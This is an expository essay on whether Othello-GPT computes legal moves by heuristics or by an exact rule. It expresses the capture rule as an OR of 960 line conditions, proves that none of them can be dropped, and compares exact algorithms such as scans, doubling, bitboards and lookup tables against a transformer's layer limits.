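# Othello move legality as an OR of line conditions: heuristics or an exact algorithm?

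## Othello's capture rule and the network trained to predict legal moves

Othello is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid and capture each other's discs by trapping them in straight lines. It has become a test case in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, and its top prediction is a legal move in all but about 0.01% of cases. Because Othello's rules are short and fully known, researchers can compare what the network computes with what a correct program would have to compute. The most important rule for this comparison is the one that determines whether a move is legal.

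### The rules

Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, so flipping a disc changes its owner. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls a capture "outflanking". A player outflanks by placing a disc on an empty square so that a row of one or more opposing discs has a disc of the player's own colour at each end. The row can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, which gives eight directions from the played square. Every square between the two end discs must hold an opposing disc, so a player may not skip over an empty square or a disc of their own colour to reach opposing discs further on.

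All outflanked discs then flip, in every direction, whether or not the player wants them to. Flipped discs do not cause further captures. A disc that ends up surrounded by enemy discs stays as it is unless it lies on a line between the disc just played and another disc of the same colour.

A move is legal if it flips at least one disc. A player passes only when they have no legal move. The game ends when neither player can move, which can happen before the board is full, and whoever has more discs wins.

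The standard notation labels columns a to h from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. *Rules and notation*, the first chapter of a book on Othello strategy, gives the starting position as black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Black moves first. In the diagram, stars mark the squares where Black may play.

```
    a b c d e f g h
 1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .
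 3  . . . * . . . .
 4  . . * W B . . .
 5  . . . B W * . .
 6  . . . . * . . .
 7  . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . .
```

Each of the four moves traps exactly one white disc:

| Black plays | Direction of the line | White disc in between | Black disc at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | right | d4 | e4 |
| d3 | down | d4 | d5 |
| e6 | up | e5 | e4 |
| f5 | left | e5 | d5 |

Being next to an opposing disc is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient. Six other empty squares also touch a white disc, and none of them is legal. The diagonal from c3 crosses two white discs, d4 and e5, and then reaches f6, which is empty. The diagonal from f6 crosses the same two discs and reaches c3, which is also empty. The squares e3 and c5 lie on opposite sides of d4, but both are empty, so Black can't capture d4 from either one. The same is true of d6 and f4, which lie on opposite sides of e5.

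In the sample game in *Rules and notation*, White's third move is to c5, which traps the black discs on d5 and e5 against a white disc on f5. The closing disc is three steps from the played square, compared with two in the opening moves. This number of steps is the flanking distance, and it runs from 2 to 7 on an 8×8 board. A line condition is one way for a move to be legal. It consists of an empty square, a direction and a flanking distance, with opposing discs in between and the mover's own disc at the end. A move is legal if it meets at least one line condition. White's second move, to f4, meets two because it flips f5 below it and e4 to its left, and either would have been enough to make it legal.

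The interpretability papers don't use standard Othello notation. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and count columns from 1, so their E3 is the standard c5. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, also uses letters for rows but counts columns from 0. In that post, one of the network's neurons appears to check the diagonal C0, D1, E2, which is a3, b4, c5 in standard notation.

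The starting layouts differ too. Li and colleagues list Black's openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which are illegal in the diagram above but become legal if the two colours in the centre swap places. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an account of the same work for a wider audience, includes a game that opens with E3, which implies the same swapped start. The capture rule works the same way on both layouts, since they are mirror images and every game on one has a mirrored game on the other. However, a move list from one source can be illegal on another source's board. Squares are in standard notation from here on.

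### What Othello-GPT receives and predicts

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It treats a game as a sentence and a move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are never empty. Nanda counts a sixty-first, a special token for passing. The input contains no board, no colours and no record of which discs flipped. It also doesn't show which squares are neighbours. Each square starts out as an arbitrary vector, so the network has to learn any geometry during training.

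A full game has 60 moves. The network receives the first 59 and, after each one, predicts the next. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games, where the moves reflect strategy, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Below, "Othello-GPT" refers to the second version, which later researchers analyzed.

Because the games are random, the ideal output depends only on which moves are legal, not on strategy. If $n$ moves are legal and the game generator picks among them with equal probability, a predictor minimises its training loss by giving each legal move a probability of $1/n$ and every other square zero. After Black's first move, for example, White always has three legal replies, so the ideal output is one third for each.

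Li and colleagues describe their data as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, or finished games. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave more ways for the game to continue. Nanda instead describes the generator as choosing each move uniformly from the legal ones, and the network's behaviour fits that description better. In the games Nanda examined, legal moves all had nearly the same log-probability, around −2, as expected if about seven moves were equally likely. Illegal moves were around −11.

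Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training a copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four openings, a quarter of the whole tree. The copy still almost always predicted legal moves in the test games, so recall of whole sequences cannot explain the result.

### How a prediction comes about

At each position in the move list the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, in two steps:

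$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The first step comes from eight attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves in the list. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of 2,048 neurons per layer, so 16,384 in the whole network. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a curve that flattens low values to nearly zero. It then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Leaving aside a rescaling of the input, a neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, bias $b$ and output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ contributes

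$$\mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x_{\text{mid}} + b)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

A neuron of this form can detect a combination of board conditions. Its weights and bias can make it active only when all of them hold, and its output vector can then raise or lower the score of a particular move.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score per move, the logit. The softmax function converts logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

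$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so equal logits give equal probabilities, and only differences between logits count. The gap between −2 and −11 in Nanda's games is a difference of 9 in the logits, which makes a legal move roughly 8,000 times as probable as an illegal one. An ideal output needs more than high scores for legal moves: the scores also have to be level, whether a move captures along one line or along five.

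Because everything in the network adds to the same residual stream, researchers can look for information there with simple tools. A linear probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts a fact, such as what stands on d3, using only weighted sums of the stream's values. If its predictions are accurate, the stream contains that fact in an easily readable form. Later parts of the network might still not use it, so researchers also interfere with the computation. In an ablation, they switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then see how the network's output changes.

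Neurons can also be scored as detectors. Plain accuracy is misleading for this. If a pattern occurs on one board in a hundred, a neuron that never becomes active is right 99% of the time. The F1-score avoids the problem by combining precision (of the boards where the neuron is active, the share that contain the pattern) with recall (of the boards that contain the pattern, the share where the neuron is active):

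$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The silent neuron has an F1-score of 0. A score of 1 requires no false alarms and no misses.

### Mine, yours or empty

Li and colleagues first trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Adding a non-linear layer to the probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The network therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a non-linear form.

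The confusion came from labelling discs as black or white. Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move, and found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, while a linear probe for black and white stayed near 75%. In hindsight this encoding is natural, because the network predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A linear probe for "black" was bound to fail because the same direction represents a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next.

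The network also uses this representation. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and, in each, added a single vector to the residual stream at every layer to change one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. They then took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted wrong inclusions and wrong omissions. The edit reduced the average from 2.7 errors per position to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02. These results are strong because the network's predicted moves after an edit are legal on a board that the move list does not describe.

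This divides the network's work into two stages. The board-state stage computes what stands on each square from the list of moves, and the legality stage computes the legal moves from the board. An ordinary program would do the first by replaying the game and updating the board after each move. The transformer cannot, because it has only eight layers in sequence and has to compute the board at all 59 positions in parallel. The legality stage needs no move history, because the current board, seen from the mover's side, determines which moves are legal.

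The stages overlap. Nanda and colleagues could read which squares are empty almost perfectly after the first layer's attention heads, but the colours took until about layer 4. From around move 30, they also found positions where the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The effect remained when they checked only the squares that make each legal move playable. One explanation they offer is that simpler cues are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's board representation still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without the edit, so any shortcuts there operate alongside the board representation and have not replaced it.

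Li and colleagues had already come across the structure of the legality stage by accident. When they altered one disc in a captured line, the network's probability for the move usually dropped, as it should. When the move captured along two lines, altering one of them did not remove the prediction. In an appendix, they attribute this to the capture rule, which they describe as "an OR-logic on top of the AND-logic". Every disc in a line must be right, but only one such line is needed. They left open how to extract that logic from the network.

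In July 2024, after examining many of the network's neurons, Lin and colleagues wrote that their best guess was that its algorithm is a "bag of independent heuristics", meaning useful rules that can give wrong answers. This description is fairly clear for the board-state stage, where the heuristics can be contrasted with a short exact procedure, replaying the game. It is harder to say what the description rules out for the legality stage. The legality rule is already a list of local alternatives, 960 line conditions in all, and a program that checked each one separately would also resemble a bag of small rules, though it would never be wrong. If the network's neurons detect these conditions one group at a time, they could be either approximating the rule or implementing it in full.

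## The legality rule as a list of 960 line conditions

To tell an approximation of the legality rule from a full implementation, a researcher needs a version of the rule that lists every case. A single formula provides this by expanding into a list of line conditions, which can be counted.

### The formula

Describe each square $t$ from the mover's side, so that exactly one of three statements is true: $\text{empty}(t)$, $\text{opp}(t)$ for an opponent's disc, or $\text{own}(t)$ for the mover's disc. Let $d$ be one of the eight directions, $s + id$ the square $i$ steps from $s$ in that direction, and $K(s,d)$ the number of steps from $s$ to the edge of the board. Then

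$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{k=2}^{K(s,d)} \left[\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} \text{opp}(s+id)\ \wedge\ \text{own}(s+kd)\ \right]$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR, and the large versions join a series of terms. The flanking distance $k$ starts at 2 because a closing disc next to the played square leaves no room for an opposing disc between them. If the edge is less than two steps away, that direction contributes no conditions.

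Copying the test for emptiness into each bracket gives one self-contained AND per line condition:

$$C_{s,d,k} = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \text{opp}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{opp}(s+(k-1)d) \wedge \text{own}(s+kd)$$

The move is legal if at least one of these conditions is true. This makes the rule an OR of ANDs, which is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). The flat form of the rule computes legality by checking each AND separately and in parallel.

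Every true-or-false rule has a DNF, so the informative part is how many ANDs it needs. The crudest DNF has a separate AND for every arrangement of discs that makes the move legal. For c3, the played square and the 25 squares on its lines can be filled in $3^{26}$ ways, or about 2.5 trillion. The formula above covers all the legal ones with 17 ANDs, because each AND involves only the squares in one stretch of one line.

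In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe individual neurons with DNFs (ORs of ANDs) and remark that this form mirrors the structure of the game's rules. One of their example queries, "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", is the line condition for a3 that one of the neurons in Nanda's post appears to detect.

Aldeghi (2023), in *Modeling and Solving Problems Using Propositional Logic and SAT Solvers*, arrived at the same formula in order to analyze whole games of Othello with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The model has a variable for every line of at least three squares, and the variable is true if and only if the first square is empty, the last holds the mover's disc and all those in between hold opposing discs. A second kind of variable marks a square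 as playable if and only if at least one line starting there meets this condition. With further constraints for turns and flips, the solver could construct complete games, and it found that the shortest possible game on an 8×8 board lasts nine moves.

Aldeghi labels discs as black or white, so the model needs two variables for each line, one for each player. Othello-GPT's labels are relative to the player making the move, so a single list of conditions can apply to both players.

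### Counting the conditions

The length of the list follows from the geometry of the board, and the counts below are arithmetic, with no experiment behind them. Take a board with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. A line that runs to the right and closes $k$ steps away can start in any of the first $n-k$ columns of any row, which gives $n(n-k)$ starting squares. The same number applies to left, up and down. A diagonal line needs room in both dimensions, so each of the four diagonal directions has $(n-k)^2$ starting squares. Together:

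$$4n(n-k) + 4(n-k)^2 = 4(n-k)(2n-k)$$

For a 6×6 board, this gives 160, 108, 64 and 28 conditions at distances 2 to 5. These total 360, the number of lines Aldeghi reports for that board.

The standard board has 1,036 line conditions. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure for what it calls board patterns. However, 76 of these can never hold in a game because they start from the four centre squares, which are never empty. That leaves 960 conditions for the 60 playable squares.

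| Flanking distance $k$ | Squares tested | Conditions, all 64 squares | From the four centre squares | From the 60 playable squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 336 | 32 | 304 |
| 3 | 4 | 260 | 32 | 228 |
| 4 | 5 | 192 | 12 | 180 |
| 5 | 6 | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| 6 | 7 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | | 1,036 | 76 | 960 |

Short lines are more common because they fit in more places, but 428 of the 960 conditions involve five squares or more. The longer conditions matter for methods that describe neurons with short rules. Singh and colleagues fit decision trees that make at most four tests in a row, and warn that such trees may miss an AND of length five.

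The same total comes out square by square:

| Squares | Number of squares | Conditions per square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Next ring inwards | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Squares around the centre | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| All playable squares | 60 | | 960 |

The number of conditions per square falls and then rises from the edge of the board to the centre. A square at the end of a row has six conditions along that row, at distances 2 to 7. A square inside the row has seven steps split between two opposite directions, and the first step in each direction gives no condition, so only five remain. Moving inwards from the edge therefore reduces the number of conditions along rows and columns. Closer to the centre, longer diagonals make up for the loss.

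Lin and colleagues say that each square has 15 to 18 patterns. That is right for the playable squares, but the centre squares have 19 each, and the paper's total of 1,036 includes those patterns. Including them slightly affects any percentage that uses 1,036 as its denominator.

Aldeghi also drops the lines that can never make a move legal. The 6×6 model begins after the first move, with five discs on the board, and 53 of the 360 lines start from one of those five occupied squares. Applying the formula's logic gives the same total, with 11 lines for each of the four centre squares and 9 for the fifth square.

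### An example: c3

Suppose c3 is empty, the opponent has discs on d3, e3, f3 and d4, and the mover has discs on g3 and e5. All other squares on c3's lines are empty. The centre squares d5 and e4 also hold discs, but neither lies on a line through c3, so their colours don't affect whether the mover can play there.

| Direction from c3 | Squares in order | Possible distances | Condition that holds |
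|---|---|---|---|
| Right | d3, e3, f3, g3, h3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | $k=4$ |
| Left | b3, a3 | 2 | none |
| Up | c2, c1 | 2 | none |
| Down | c4, c5, c6, c7, c8 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| Up and left | b2, a1 | 2 | none |
| Up and right | d2, e1 | 2 | none |
| Down and left | b4, a5 | 2 | none |
| Down and right | d4, e5, f6, g7, h8 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | $k=2$ |

Two of the 17 conditions hold. One is $\text{empty}(c3) \wedge \text{opp}(d3) \wedge \text{opp}(e3) \wedge \text{opp}(f3) \wedge \text{own}(g3)$, and the other is $\text{empty}(c3) \wedge \text{opp}(d4) \wedge \text{own}(e5)$. A move to c3 would flip four discs, three along the row and one on the diagonal.

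A change to the board makes c3 illegal only if it leaves no condition true along either the row or the diagonal. If d4 belonged to the mover, the diagonal condition would fail, but c3 would stay legal because of the row. If e3 belonged to the mover, c3 would still capture along the row, but through a different condition, with d3 as the only disc in between and a distance of 2 instead of 4. If e3 were empty, no condition along the row would hold.

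### At most one condition per direction

As the swap at e3 illustrates, at most one line condition can hold in each direction from a square $s$. Suppose two conditions in direction $d$ both hold, at distances $k$ and $j$ with $k < j$. The first requires the mover's disc on $s+kd$. The second requires opposing discs on every square from $s+d$ to $s+(j-1)d$, which includes $s+kd$. A square cannot hold both players' discs, so the two conditions cannot both hold. This enforces the rule against skipping over one's own discs.

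Different directions share only the played square, so a move can satisfy conditions in several directions at once, up to the number of directions with room for a capture. That number is three for the 16 squares that are corners or touch one, five for 32 other squares near the edge, and eight for the 12 squares around the centre. A move at c3 captures in all eight directions if the opponent holds its eight neighbours and the mover holds a1, c1, e1, a3, e3, a5, c5 and e5.

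In arithmetic terms, count a true condition as 1 and a false one as 0. The conditions for one direction then add up to 0 or 1, so an ordinary sum does the work of the OR:

$$N(s) = \sum_{d}\ \sum_{k} C_{s,d,k}, \qquad \text{legal}(s) \iff N(s) \geq 1$$

The total $N(s)$ is the number of directions in which the move captures. This matters for a network whose neurons add their outputs to a shared stream. Adding up perfect detectors for a single direction never counts the same capture twice, but the sum across directions can be anything from 0 to 8, even though the correct output is the same for every total of 1 or more.

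### No condition is redundant

Every condition is necessary, despite the large overlap between directions. If the board holds only the discs that one condition requires, the move is legal, but no other condition for that square holds, because every other direction begins with an empty square. Without that condition, the formula would wrongly reject the move.

Real boards always have discs on the four centre squares, and the argument still holds when these are included. Any centre square that the line leaves unused gets one of the mover's discs, or an opposing disc if it lies further along in the same direction. The other directions then contain no opposing discs, so no captures are possible along them. Each of the 960 conditions therefore has a test board on which it alone makes the move legal.

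A cleverer choice of ANDs would not shorten the list either. Suppose a single AND were true on the test boards of two different conditions for the same square $s$. An AND tests each square independently, so it would also be true on any hybrid board that takes the content of each square from one of the two. Some hybrid always makes $s$ illegal:

- If the conditions lie in different directions, take the squares of each direction from the board on which that direction does not capture.
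- If they lie in the same direction at distances $k$ and $j$, with $k$ smaller than $j$, take $s+kd$ from the second board, where it holds an opposing disc. Take everything beyond it from the first board, where none of those squares holds the mover's disc. The row of opposing discs now has nothing to close it.

An AND that is true on such a hybrid would accept an illegal move. Every test board therefore needs its own AND, so 960 is the minimum number of ANDs for any DNF that is correct on all boards with a filled centre.

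These proofs use some arrangements of discs that players may be unable to reach. For example, the test board for the a1 condition that runs through b1 and closes on c1 has discs on b1, c1 and the four centre squares, with a gap between the two groups. Takizawa points out in *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions* that the discs in any reachable position form one connected group, counting diagonal neighbours as connected, so this test board cannot occur in a game. Adding the mover's discs on c2 and c3 would close the gap without giving a1 another way to be legal, but connectedness does not guarantee that a position is reachable.

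A result can depend on whether it covers arbitrary boards or only reachable ones. Takizawa used solvers to find the largest number of legal moves a player can have. It is 34 if the only restriction is that the centre is filled, and 33 among positions that a game can reach. Before establishing the figure of 33, Takizawa generated more than 1,000 unrestricted positions with very many legal moves, and none was reachable.

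In the starting position, each of Black's four legal moves meets exactly one condition, so at least those four conditions are necessary in actual play. The test boards do not show whether the other 956 are also necessary, because that depends on which positions a game can reach. If a condition were never the only one making a move legal in any reachable position, a mechanism could omit it and still be exact on every board that occurs in a game. Othello-GPT was trained only on such boards, so its training would have given it no reason to learn the omitted condition.

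### What is inherent in the rule

The 960 cases are inherent in the legality rule in the sense that any mechanism that is correct on all boards must give the right answer on all 960 test boards, and a mechanism that neglects one condition fails on at least one board. The mechanism does not need a separate part for each case.

Ordinary programs can share work between conditions. Takizawa's move generator, for example, stores the board as two 64-bit integers and finds all legal moves using only arithmetic, bit operations and shifts. The first formula in this section also shares some work. The full DNF contains 4,364 tests of individual squares, and moving the test for emptiness outside the ORs reduces this to 3,464. Nested formulas can share many more tests.

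The parts of a correct mechanism also need not match the line conditions one to one. In the c3 example, the tests that e3 and f3 hold opposing discs could be loosened to tests that they are not empty. The altered AND would still never accept an illegal move, because if d3 is the opponent's, g3 is the mover's and there is no gap between them, the first of the mover's discs along the row completes a capture. A neuron with these looser tests would make no false alarms as a detector of legal moves, but it would look like an imprecise detector of the condition at distance 4, because it would also be active on some boards where the capture is shorter.

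The 960 conditions can be described briefly as copies of 48 patterns, one for each combination of eight directions and six distances, placed wherever they fit on the board. In a comment on the post by Lin and colleagues, one reader notes that a legality program written as a few nested loops performs a long series of local checks when it runs. Another reader argues that a network with one general pattern detector would still have to apply it everywhere on the board in a single pass, which might save nothing over having separate detectors.

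## Other exact ways to compute the same rule

The flat form tests every possible place for the closing disc separately. A program can instead walk along each line from the played square, past one or more opposing discs, and check whether the next square holds one of the mover's discs. Programmers have several other ways to get the same answer, all exact on every board. They differ in how much work they repeat and in how many steps depend on earlier ones.

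### A loop over squares and directions

Most programmers would write the walk directly:

```
for each empty square s:
    for each of the 8 directions d:
        t = s + d
        passed = 0
        while t is on the board and holds an opposing disc:
            t = t + d
            passed = passed + 1
        if passed > 0 and t is on the board and holds the mover's disc:
            s is legal
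```

In the c3 example, the opponent has discs on d3, e3, f3 and d4, and the mover has discs on g3 and e5. The loop reads 12 squares: four to the right of c3, two on the diagonal towards h8, and one in each of the other six directions. The 17 line conditions for c3 contain 52 tests of squares other than c3. For example, they test d3 four times, once for each distance at which the row could close.

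The loop saves work because what it reads on each square determines whether it reads the next. Two walks in the same direction never read the same square, since the one that starts further back stops at or before the empty square where the other began. A whole board therefore takes at most 420 reads, one for each square and each direction from which a walk can enter it. A neural network can't save work this way because its connections are the same for every board. It would need a place for each of the 1,456 reads in all possible walks.

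### The scan form

Fixed connections can still share work if the calculation runs backwards, from the far end of the line towards the played square. Let $R(t,d)$ be true when $t$ holds an opposing disc and the unbroken run of opposing discs from $t$ in direction $d$ ends at one of the mover's discs. Then

$$R(t,d) = \text{opp}(t) \wedge \big[\,\text{own}(t+d) \vee R(t+d,d)\,\big]$$

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_d R(s+d,d)$$

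with $R$ false wherever $t+d$ is off the board. To the right of c3, $R(f3)$ is true because g3 is the mover's. That makes $R(e3)$ true, which makes $R(d3)$ true, and c3 needs only $R(d3)$. If c3 held an opposing disc instead, b3 could use the same $R(d3)$ without anyone computing it again. Substituting each $R$ into the one before it and multiplying out gives back the line conditions of the flat form, so the two agree on every board.

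The scan form needs a partial result only where a square has room behind it for the played square and room ahead of it for the closing disc. An 8×8 board has 336 such cases, compared with 1,036 line conditions. Excluding the four centre squares as starting points shortens the flat list to 960, but all 336 partial results are still needed because captures starting further back pass through the same squares. With two-input AND and OR gates, the scan form for the 60 playable squares takes 900 gates, while the flat form takes 3,404 even with the emptiness test outside the ORs.

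The drawback is that the steps must run in sequence. For a move to a1 along row 1, the calculation has to settle g1 before f1, f1 before e1, and so on down to b1, six steps in all.

### Doubling

A third arrangement shortens the wait by joining stretches of line that have already been worked out. For the $L$ squares that start at $t$ and run in direction $d$, keep two facts. $P_L(t)$ is true if all of them hold opposing discs. $G_L(t)$ is true if one of them holds the mover's disc and only opposing discs come before it. For single squares, $P_1$ is just $\text{opp}$ and $G_1$ is just $\text{own}$. Two neighbouring stretches then combine into one of twice the length:

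$$G_{2L}(t) = G_L(t) \vee \big[P_L(t) \wedge G_L(t+Ld)\big], \qquad P_{2L}(t) = P_L(t) \wedge P_L(t+Ld)$$

Three rounds are enough because they produce stretches of eight squares, and at most seven squares can follow the played one. The move captures in direction $d$ if $\text{opp}(s+d)$ and $G_8(s+d)$ are both true. For example, to the right of c3, the first round finds that d3 and e3 are both the opponent's and that f3 and g3 end in a capture. The second round joins the two pairs, and the third changes nothing.

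Computer scientists call this technique parallel prefix, and fast adding circuits use it for carries. In binary addition, a column of digits can start a carry, pass one on or stop it, just as on an Othello line the mover's disc starts the signal, opposing discs pass it on and an empty square stops it. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* gave a textbook adder of constant depth as an example of a circuit whose parts look like unrelated Boolean operations. That kind of adder uses the flat form to compute carries. It takes an OR over the columns where a carry could have started and, for each of these, an AND over all the columns the carry has to pass through.

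Doubling takes 728 merges on an 8×8 board, more than the 336 partial results of the scan form, in exchange for half the steps.

### Bitboards

Othello engines usually run the scan for all squares at once, using the same pair of 64-bit integers as Takizawa's move generator. In the pseudocode, `own` marks the mover's discs, `opp` marks the opponent's, and `shift(X, d)` moves every mark in X one step in direction d and deletes any that leave the board.

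```
empty = NOT (own OR opp)
legal = nothing
for each of the 8 directions d:
    run = shift(own, d) AND opp
    repeat 5 times:
        run = run OR (shift(run, d) AND opp)
    legal = legal OR (shift(run, d) AND empty)
```

The marks start on the mover's discs and travel towards the square to be played, so the capture to the right of c3 turns up when d is left. Starting from g3, row 3 develops like this:

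| Step | Marked squares in row 3 |
|---|---|
| First shift | f3 |
| First repeat | f3, e3 |
| Second repeat | f3, e3, d3 |
| Remaining repeats | no change |
| Last shift, empty squares only | c3 |

When d is up and left, the mark from e5 moves to d4 and then to c3, so the program finds that capture too. A full board takes about 160 operations on 64-bit integers, not counting the masks that delete marks at the edges. The masks are necessary because the integer stores the board as one long row, in which the square after h3 is a4.

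In *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, Yamana recommends this representation for Othello programs because one instruction acts on many squares. Modern processors can also replace four 64-bit calculations with one 256-bit calculation. Yamana's engine, Egaroucid, runs about 1.5 times as fast with such instructions as without them.

Code this compressed is easy to get wrong, so engine programmers check it with perft, a count of every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Any two exact procedures must get the same number. Yamana lists 4 sequences after one move, 12 after two, 56 after three and 390,216 after eight. Shallow counts leave some line conditions untested, though. A capture at distance 7 along an edge needs seven discs already on that edge, so it can't happen within the first seven moves, and a program missing that condition would still pass every count up to depth seven.

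### Looking the answer up

A program can also replace the walk with a table lookup. A line of eight squares has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible fillings, and the table stores, for each one, which empty squares are capturing moves along that line. With M for the mover, O for the opponent and a dot for an empty square, row 3 in the example reads `...OOOM.`, and its entry is "third square". The program looks up the 8 rows, the 8 columns and the 22 diagonals with at least three squares, then combines the results. Diagonals shorter than eight squares can use the same table if the program fills the missing places with empty squares and ignores any moves there.

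The table is always right, although nothing in it looks like a rule about trapping discs and someone could have copied its entries without knowing how Othello works. It does depend on one part of the rule, that each line can be judged alone. A table that ignored this would need $3^{26}$ entries to cover all of c3's lines together.

Here are the five alternatives alongside the flat form. The sizes cover all 64 starting squares. The step counts exclude the final stage, which combines the directions and checks that the square is empty.

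| Procedure | Size | Steps in sequence | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat form | 1,036 conditions | 1 | nothing |
| Loop | at most 420 reads | up to 7 per walk, one walk after another | the same few lines of code for every square and direction |
| Scan form | 336 partial results | 6 | each partial result, among all squares further back on the line |
| Doubling | 728 merges | 3 | each stretch, among the longer stretches that contain it |
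| Bitboards | about 160 operations on 64-bit integers | 6 | each operation, among all 64 squares |
| Table lookup | 6,561 entries, 38 lookups | 1 | one table, among all lines |

The methods' sizes are measured in different units, so only the flat form, scan form and doubling can be compared directly. The flat form is about three times as large as the scan form, which is a small increase for finishing in one step. The gap grows with board size, and on a 16×16 board the flat form would have 10,780 conditions and the scan form 1,680 partial results, although the scan would take 14 steps. Othello's standard board is small enough that listing every case is a reasonable engineering choice.

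### What fits into a few layers

A transformer can carry out only as many sequential steps as it has layers, and Othello-GPT uses most of its eight layers to compute the board state. Lin and colleagues report in a footnote to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network mostly finishes computing the board state around layer 5, counting from 0, and computes which moves are legal in the last two layers. The two stages overlap, but a legality stage that waited for the finished board would have only two or three MLPs, too few for six scan steps. Doubling needs three rounds and a final stage, so it would fit only if it started before the board state was complete.

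The flat form fits easily in one MLP layer, because one neuron can test a whole line condition. If the residual stream held each fact about the board as a clean 0 or 1, a neuron could test a condition with five facts by adding the five values and subtracting 4. The result would be 1 if all five facts hold and 0 or less otherwise. The activation function would then remove the negative values, though GELU does so only approximately. All 960 conditions would take 960 neurons, and one MLP layer in Othello-GPT has 2,048.

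Bitboards lose their advantage in a neural network. A processor can AND 64 bits in one instruction, but a network needs a separate neuron for each of the 64 squares, so the bitboard procedure becomes the scan form again. The lookup table is worse because, with one neuron for each way to fill a line, the 16 rows and columns alone would need 104,976 neurons, more than six times as many as the network has.

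Neurons can also do something that AND gates cannot, which is to weigh their inputs differently. This allows an exact check of a whole direction in one sum. Number the squares in direction $d$ from 1 to $K$, starting next to the played square, and compute

$$S(s,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} 2^{K-i}\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 0 for an opposing disc, $+1$ for the mover's disc and $-1$ for an empty square. The one exception is the first square, where the mover's disc also counts as $-1$ because it leaves nothing to capture. Each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the first square without an opposing disc fixes the sign of the sum. The move captures in that direction exactly when $S$ is positive. To the right of c3 the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The three opposing discs add nothing, g3 adds 2 and the empty h3 subtracts 1, which gives a total of 1.

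The 60 playable squares need 304 such sums. Two neurons per sum can turn any positive whole number into exactly 1, so 608 neurons in one layer could replace 960. In principle, training could have produced something smaller than the flat form at the same depth.

It would be fragile, however. On a line with seven squares after the played one, the nearest square has a weight of 64, and the smallest passing sum is 1. A 2% error in the network's representation of that square would move the sum by 1.28, enough to change the answer. The same error would move a flat-form neuron's sum by only 0.02, and the gap between passing and failing there is also 1. Many simple checks would therefore be more reliable than a few finely balanced ones in a network that reads its board from a noisy internal representation.

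### Does a general rule save anything?

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post asked what a better solution would look like. One of them tried to imagine a systematic procedure that a person could program into Othello-GPT's weights by hand, and came up with little. A module that works out which discs flip needs to know who owned them before the move, and that depends on its own results for earlier moves. By the time the model has computed the finished board at an earlier position in the move list, it has reached a late layer, and the early layers at the next position can't use the result. This is a serious obstacle to computing the board state, but not to working out which moves are legal once the board state is known.

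The same commenter argued that, for legality, a general pattern detector would still have to run once for every place on the board. That is correct for Othello-GPT's architecture. The network uses the same weights at all 59 positions in the move list, so the neurons that check c3 after move 10 also check it after move 40. But one vector represents all the squares of the board, and the architecture doesn't share weights between c3 and d3. The 48 relative patterns fit on the board in 960 places, an average of 20 each, and each place needs its own neuron.

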